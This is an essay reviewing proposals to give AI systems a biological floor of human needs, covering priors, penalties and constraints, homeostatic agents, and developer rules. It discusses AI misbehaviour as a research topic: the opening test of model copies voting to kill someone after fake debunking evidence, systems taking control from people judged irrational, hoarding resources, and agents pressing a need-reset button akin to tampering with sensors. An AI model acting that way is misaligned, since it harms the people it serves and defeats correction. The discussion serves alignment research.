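They suggest an experiment about the belief that premature death is bad. Researchers would set up three copies of a language model with different moral outlooks and give them invented evidence that this belief evolved without any connection to moral truth. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. The person would not exist, but the copies would not know that. Killing would require a unanimous vote, so the arrangement would pass the test if at least one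 copy voted against it.

Dale and Saad think it is worse for an AI system to change its values too readily than not readily enough, because a wrong response to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful and otherwise safe system dangerous, while a correct response would not make a dangerous system safe. So they would rather AI systems change too little than too much, and they want these systems to let people correct them.

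None of this casts doubt on the claim that people want to breathe. That claim is a prediction about what people prefer, and an evolutionary explanation of a preference makes it more believable that people have it. Debunking arguments apply to the further claim that suffocating is bad, or that other people ought to prevent it. They could also indirectly change people's informed preferences. Someone who learns that a craving for sugar is left over from a time of scarcity may decide to resist it, and someone who learns how tribal loyalties evolved may trust them less. But learning how the desire to breathe evolved is very unlikely to weaken it.

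### Copying people or starting from principles

Kim and colleagues share Hume's objection to deriving values from facts alone. They give the example of arguing that lying must be ethical because few people tell the truth. Adding the premise that machines ought to have human values closes the logical gap, but they consider it a bad premise, since people cheat and do not want machines to learn to cheat from them.

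Kim and colleagues contrast two ways of giving a machine values. In mimetic alignment, the machine imitates people, so it would be as honest as the average person. In anchored alignment, its designers start from values worth having for their own sake, so it would be honest as a rule. Most practical systems would mix the two. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. This worked because the pedestrians were polite, and the wheelchair might have learned to shove if it had been trained on a crowded street in New York.

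The objection is serious for Miller, who infers what an AI system should respect from what the body does. Dearnaley tries to avoid it by saying that he is only describing what humans value. But he also recommends that AI systems serve those values, and evolutionary psychology cannot show that they should.

A biological floor can meet the objection in two ways. Kim and colleagues list health and physical security among the values worth having for their own sake, so a designer could base the floor directly on these. The designer could instead start from the principle that an AI system should help people get what they want, and use biology only to predict what that is. The system would not be imitating anyone. A robot can bring a thirsty man a glass of water without being thirsty itself or sharing his opinions.

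### Floors that do not come from biology

Other researchers also want a minimum standard for AI systems but think it should not be based on either biology or preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people derive their preferences from their values and reasons, often only when they have to choose, and that the results change with the situation. The researchers propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

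People negotiating standards for a cooking assistant would surely agree that it must not recommend poisonous mushrooms. They would need to know which mushrooms are poisonous, but they would not need evolutionary theory. Such an agreement could protect bodily needs about as well as a biological floor, provided that at least one negotiator thought of those needs.

Kazeev and Phan propose a more fixed standard. They argue that our evolved values served short-term survival and tribal cohesion, and do not suit large societies with powerful technology. They would train AI systems for competence, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. A system that cannot help within those limits should refuse. Within them, it can adapt to local customs and to legitimate disagreements, such as how much adult children owe their parents.

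A system trained only on health outcomes could learn to exaggerate how well a treatment works, because this might persuade more patients to take it. Kazeev and Phan's limits rule out this kind of paternalism, however much it helps. The system would be allowed to choose its emphasis carefully, as a tactful doctor does, but not to lie.

An obvious objection is that this floor reflects only the culture of the modern West. Kazeev and Phan concede that they write from within a tradition, but they answer that each part of the floor depends on something other than popularity. Accuracy depends on the facts, competence on results, honesty on what the system itself takes to be true, and lawfulness on whether rules apply to everyone predictably. Thresholds for bodily harm don't depend on popularity either, since arsenic damages the body whatever the local majority thinks of it.

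Yet Kazeev and Phan's floor does not include a rule against harming the body. They do not want AI systems to endorse physical punishment of children, which they say about 30% of adults worldwide consider necessary for raising a child properly. But they also report that hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so respect for the law would not stop a system from endorsing it there. An accurate and competent adviser would probably tell parents about the harm, but only because the research on children's health is so clear. A rule against injuring children would be simpler.

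### What developers tell their models about risk to life

AI companies have already written rules that work somewhat like a floor. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. A business that builds a product on Claude may limit it to a narrow topic, such as train tickets, but Anthropic still wants Claude to direct people to emergency services or give them basic safety information when a life is at risk.

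Anthropic takes a different approach to risks that people choose for themselves. Under its constitution for Claude, if someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only them, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favor autonomy. The constitution also distinguishes reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection from reliance they would not, which is close to the idea of an informed preference.

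These rules resemble the least intrusive way to use a floor, which is to make something available. Suppose a man asks about fasting for ten days. Claude could explain the dangers, suggest that he see a doctor first, and still answer his question. If he later writes that he has collapsed and has chest pains, Claude should tell him to call an ambulance. He may ignore the advice, and if he is in no danger, it has taken only a few seconds of his time.

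Suicide is the exception. In its published Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to encourage or enable self-harm, even when a user asks for help with it. Miller would defend such a rule by pointing out that the rest of a suicidal student's body is still working to keep him alive. Better support for the rule is that most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide, which suggests that for many of them the wish to die was temporary.

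## How a biological floor could be combined with learned preferences

Rules like Anthropic's and OpenAI's deal mainly with emergencies. Most of the time, an AI system that looks after someone would have to weigh what it has learned about that person's preferences against general facts about human bodies, and its designers would have to decide how. They cannot rely on behaviour alone, because the same behaviour can fit opposite preferences, as with the family choosing between two wells.

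### One poker hand, two opposite explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. A reward function *R* scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. A planner *p* turns those wants into behaviour, complete with the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, and has to work out both parts from:

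*p*(*R*) = π

In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win big, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Calling is a sensible way to pursue either goal, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand.

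Even an observer who knew what Alice would do in every possible situation could not work out what she wants from her behaviour alone. For any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour, even if it is one that ignores her wants. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either, because a person who competently works against the opposite of *R* takes hardly any longer to describe than one who competently pursues *R*. It is simpler still to suppose that Alice wants nothing and just acts as she does. A realistic account of her biases would be more complicated than any of these.

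In practice, we would learn what Alice wants by watching her on other evenings, for instance when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this works only because we already assume a lot about people, such as that they do not usually try to defeat their own aims. They call these beliefs normative assumptions and argue that people must share them, since people often agree about what someone else wants.

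### What physiology can and cannot supply

Suppose a thirsty woman walks past an empty bucket to a full one. She would die without water, and we can safely assume that she doesn't want to die. We can therefore rule out the theories that she wants nothing and that she is choosing what she likes least.

Physiology can also supply assumptions about the planner, because it shows which dangers people fail to sense. If those assumptions included the fact that arsenic has no taste, a system would not treat a family's choice of a contaminated well as evidence that they do not mind arsenic.

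These assumptions leave most of *R* undetermined. Knowing that Alice would rather drink than die of thirst does not show whether she wants Bob or his money. To infer that from how she plays poker, an observer has to assume that she is roughly as competent at cards as at finding a drink, and the physiology of thirst is no evidence for that. Nor can the observer tell from physiology how much she values, for example, an hour's sleep relative to an hour with friends.

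Evolutionary history doesn't fill the gap. Some researchers have suggested treating apparent biases as behaviour that was rational in our ancestors' environment. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

### Prior, penalty and constraint

A designer could build facts about the body into a system in three ways. In the formulas below, *V*(*a*) is the system's estimate of how much the person would like option *a*, based on asking them and watching what they do, and *d*(*a*) is how far that option would take some bodily variable outside its safe range.

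- *Prior.* The system begins with a probability that a claim *N* about the person is true, and revises it when it gets evidence *E*:

  P(*N* given *E*) = P(*E* given *N*) × P(*N*) / P(*E*)

- *Penalty.* The system subtracts an amount that grows as the variable leaves its range, with a weight *w* that the designer chooses:

  score(*a*) = *V*(*a*) − *w* × *d*(*a*)²

- *Constraint.* The system picks the option with the highest *V*(*a*) among those where *d*(*a*) = 0. A close relative is strict priority, which ranks options by *d* and uses *V* only to break ties.

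Enough evidence can overturn a prior, and a strong enough preference can outweigh a penalty. No learned preference can outweigh a constraint.

### A user who says five hours is enough

Suppose an assistant plans a user's week, and the user says that five hours' sleep a night is enough. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.97 that the user needs about seven hours, and 0.03 that they are a natural short sleeper. A natural short sleeper would say that five hours is enough with a probability of 0.95. Someone who needs seven might well say the same, because people on short nights lose track of their own impairment, so we can put that probability at 0.6. Then:

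(0.97 × 0.6) / (0.97 × 0.6 + 0.03 × 0.95) = 0.582 / 0.6105 ≈ 0.95

The user's statement that five hours is enough lowers the probability that they need seven only from 0.97 to 0.95. The change is small both because the prior was high and because people are poor judges of their own sleep. If only 5% of those who needed seven hours would say that five was enough, the same statement would lower the probability to 0.63.

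Better evidence would have more effect. Suppose the user takes attention tests during several weeks of five-hour nights and shows no decline. We might expect this result from 90% of short sleepers and 10% of other people. The probability would then fall from 0.95 to 0.69, and a second, independent result like it would lower it to 0.20.

If the user says every morning that five hours is enough, the assistant learns almost nothing new from the repetition, because the same misjudgement produces each statement. An assistant that counted ten such mornings as ten independent pieces of evidence would end up at about 0.25 and wrongly conclude that the user was probably a short sleeper.

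Even a correct result of 0.95 is about what the user needs, not what the user wants. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system that models people as bad at pursuing their own goals will estimate that they would get more of what they want if it took control. An assistant that is 95% sure about a user's sleep has a good reason to mention the evidence, but not to lock the user's phone at eleven.

### The same calculation for a hunger striker

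Suppose a prisoner is fasting to get a retrial, not because she thinks she can live without food. Let *N* be the claim that she needs food, with a prior of 0.9999. Her refusal to eat is about equally likely whether or not *N* is true, so the probability of *N* stays at about 0.9999. The calculation does not determine whether to feed her.

The result is different for the claim that she wants someone to feed her. Suppose this is true of 98% of people who have stopped eating for any reason. She has refused repeatedly, in private, after a doctor explained the consequences. If someone who wanted to be fed would do that with a probability of 0.001, and someone who didn't with a probability of 0.9, the chance that she wants it drops from 98% to about 5%. A refusal can therefore outweigh a prior about wants, but it doesn't change a prior about needs, so a designer has to be clear about which of the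 two a system contains. Whether the remaining 5% chance could justify feeding her by force is an ethical question, and the World Medical Association holds that it could not.

### Rewards for returning to a set point

For the penalty, there is a worked-out model in the study of animal behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, wanted to explain how animals learn to keep their bodies in balance. They define an animal's drive *D* as its distance from a set point, the ideal level of each bodily variable:

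*D* = (Σ |*h*ᵢ* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

Here *h*ᵢ is the current level of a variable such as water or temperature, and *h*ᵢ* is its set point. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

Suppose *n* is 4 and *m* is 2. An animal that is 3 units short of water and drinks 2 reduces its drive from 9 to 1, for a reward of 8. If it is only 1 unit short and drinks 3, it overshoots by 2, and its drive rises from 1 to 4. Drinking too much therefore produces a negative reward of −3.

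With these values, one need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. If the animal in the first case is also 4 units short of food, the same drink reduces its drive only from 18.4 to 16.0, a reward of about 2.3. This fits evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, for example, but it would be a poor way to look after a person, because starving does not make thirst less dangerous. A designer could avoid the effect by summing the squared distances without taking a root.

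Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an animal values later rewards less than immediate ones, it maximises its total reward by minimising its deviations from its physiological set point, discounted at the same rate. Without discounting, the total depends only on the animal's state at the start and the end. A day of nearly fatal thirst that ended with a drink would then score the same as a comfortable day, so a system that looks after people would have to count deviations throughout the day.

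They also simulated overeating by adding a bonus for tasty food. The simulated animal settled above its set point, where the bonus balanced the penalty for further excess. A system that combined learned preferences with a penalty would similarly let people go somewhat outside the healthy range for things they enjoy, which seems right for foods like cake. A floor also needs a range with no penalty, much as Jensen and Miller's penalty for hunger is almost flat once a household has enough to eat.

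Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues that bounded goals are safer for AI systems than goals with no upper limit. His *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024) proposes tests that treat biological goals as having a target. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) explains that too much of a biological good harms what the organism was trying to achieve. For things like money, where more is usually still better, it recommends diminishing returns, so that each additional unit counts for less.

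If a system's target is to bring someone enough water, it gains nothing by bringing more. It could still go to extremes to make sure it succeeds, for example by hoarding water to raise the chance of meeting tomorrow's target from 99.9% to 99.99%. A limit on the target therefore has to come with limits on the resources the system may use to reach it.

### Experiments with homeostatic agents

Pihlakas and Kuriakose asked two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep numbers near a target for 100 steps while random changes pushed them away. Both models largely succeeded with one number. With two, they often did well at first and then increased one without limit, although the feedback correctly penalised excess. In one trial, GPT-4o mini ended almost 11,000 units above a target that it could have held with adjustments of a few units. The result shows that penalising excess in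 the feedback is not always enough to prevent it, though it is weak evidence about current systems because both models are small and old.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) trained simple agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had three artificial needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5, so the starting drive was 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and no agent could earn more than that from relieving its needs. Some agents also had a button that reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

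The agents could have earned about twice as much reward by pressing the button once or twice and also reaching the goal as by never reaching it. Instead, their actions stayed close to random, and in some runs they pressed the button less often than chance. Metoyer treats this as a failure of learning rather than a flaw in how the reward was specified. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored performance on the task in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3. For a system that looks after a person, the equivalent of pressing the button would be manipulating a sensor, such as warming the thermometer because that is easier than warming the flat.

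The same experiments offer some support for rewarding the change in drive instead of each act of relief. When Metoyer gave agents a fixed reward for every pick-up, all 20 runs ended with agents picking up objects repeatedly, about 297 times an episode. A carer rewarded for each glass of water would have a similar reason to keep a patient thirsty. If the reward is the change in the patient's drive, the carer loses at least as much when the patient gets thirsty as they gain from the next glass.

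It also matters whose body the penalty tracks. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated two agents, only one of which could reach food. That agent could eat or pass the food to its partner. When its drive depended only on its own energy, it hardly ever shared, even if it could see that its partner was starving. It did share when half of the partner's drive counted as its own:

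*D* = *D*(self) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

An agent with this formula that could not see the partner's energy passed food too often, while one that could see it passed food mainly when the partner was low on energy.

These results bear on a proposal by Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, to give AI agents vulnerable bodies and the possibility of death. They argue that such agents would come to care for others because their own long-term survival would depend on cooperation. That may happen where agents do depend on each other, but an agent that needs food also has a reason to keep it rather than share it.

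### How each design fails

| Problem | Prior | Penalty | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | Good evidence can correct it | Small errors do little harm | Small errors can change the outcome completely |
| Unusual body | Yields to tests | Charges the person every day | Overrules the person every day |
| Competent refusal | Yields, if the prior is about wants | Overrules it once the harm is large enough | Overrules it at once |
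| Two floors conflict | Gives no guidance | Spreads the shortage | Leaves no permitted option |
| Costly floor | Gives no guidance | Spends up to a limit set by *w* | Spends everything |

A constraint set at the wrong threshold can fail to protect people from heat. If a system's constraint were set at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, the old theoretical limit, the system would do nothing for an old man in a flat at 33°C, even though his body would already be overheating. A penalty that started at 28°C would make the system act earlier, even if 28°C were not exactly right either.

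A penalty can eventually override a person's refusal even if her wishes haven't changed. Suppose a hunger striker's wish to continue is worth a constant 100 points to her, and the penalty equals the square of the number of days without food. The system would respect her decision on day 9, when the penalty is 81, and override it on day 11, when it is 121. Giving her wish more points would only delay the override. An access floor avoids this problem because bringing meals to her cell satisfies all three designs whether or not she eats them.

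If the floor is a hard constraint, it may be impossible to satisfy when two people's needs conflict. If two people each need 3 litres of water and there are only 4, no division keeps both above the floor. A penalty on each person's squared shortfall is lower for 2 litres each (1 + 1 = 2) than for 3 litres and 1 (0 + 4 = 4). Equal shares seem fair if both can get by on 2 litres for a while. If nobody can survive on less than 3, the penalty has the wrong shape, because equal shares kill both people when an unequal split could have saved one. Caring about the other person does not remove the conflict. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) found that simulated agents that shared a partner's distress brought it food when bodies used little energy, but did not reliably save it when bodies used more.

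Giving the biological floor strict priority is most dangerous when no level of exposure is known to be harmless, as with lead. A system that put reducing lead exposure above everything else would spend a family's last dollar on removing a trace of lead dust rather than on a birthday present. With a penalty based on the squared distance from the floor, the system would stop spending on lead much earlier, because the penalty is close to zero when the distance is very small.

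### Which design suits which need

A biological floor for sleep works well as a prior because people differ, the threshold is uncertain, and there are often good reasons to stay up. An assistant can start by assuming that users need seven hours, tell them how unreliable their own impressions of how well they cope are, and lower its estimate if tests show that they cope well with less.

For food, it makes sense to penalize lack of access but not people's choice to leave food uneaten. Harm from hunger increases gradually, and adults can usually feel it, so their choices can help show where the penalty should begin. For young children, the penalty should instead depend on what they eat.

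A system that controls heating needs two of the designs, a penalty and a constraint. It can learn whether someone prefers 21°C or 27°C and apply a penalty as conditions approach the limit for a person of that age. A constraint makes sense only near lethal temperatures, where bodies differ much less. It should restrict only what the system does with the heating, so that people can still use a sauna.

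A constraint is most justified for a poison that people cannot sense and gain nothing from, such as carbon monoxide. Arsenic would also qualify if a clean well were always close by. In Barisal, however, avoiding arsenic could mean drinking germs, so a constraint on arsenic alone would have repeated the mistake that followed the testing campaign. A penalty on both hazards would have been safer. Alcohol does not qualify because people enjoy it, so a system that orders a family's groceries could refuse to buy death cap mushrooms but still buy wine.
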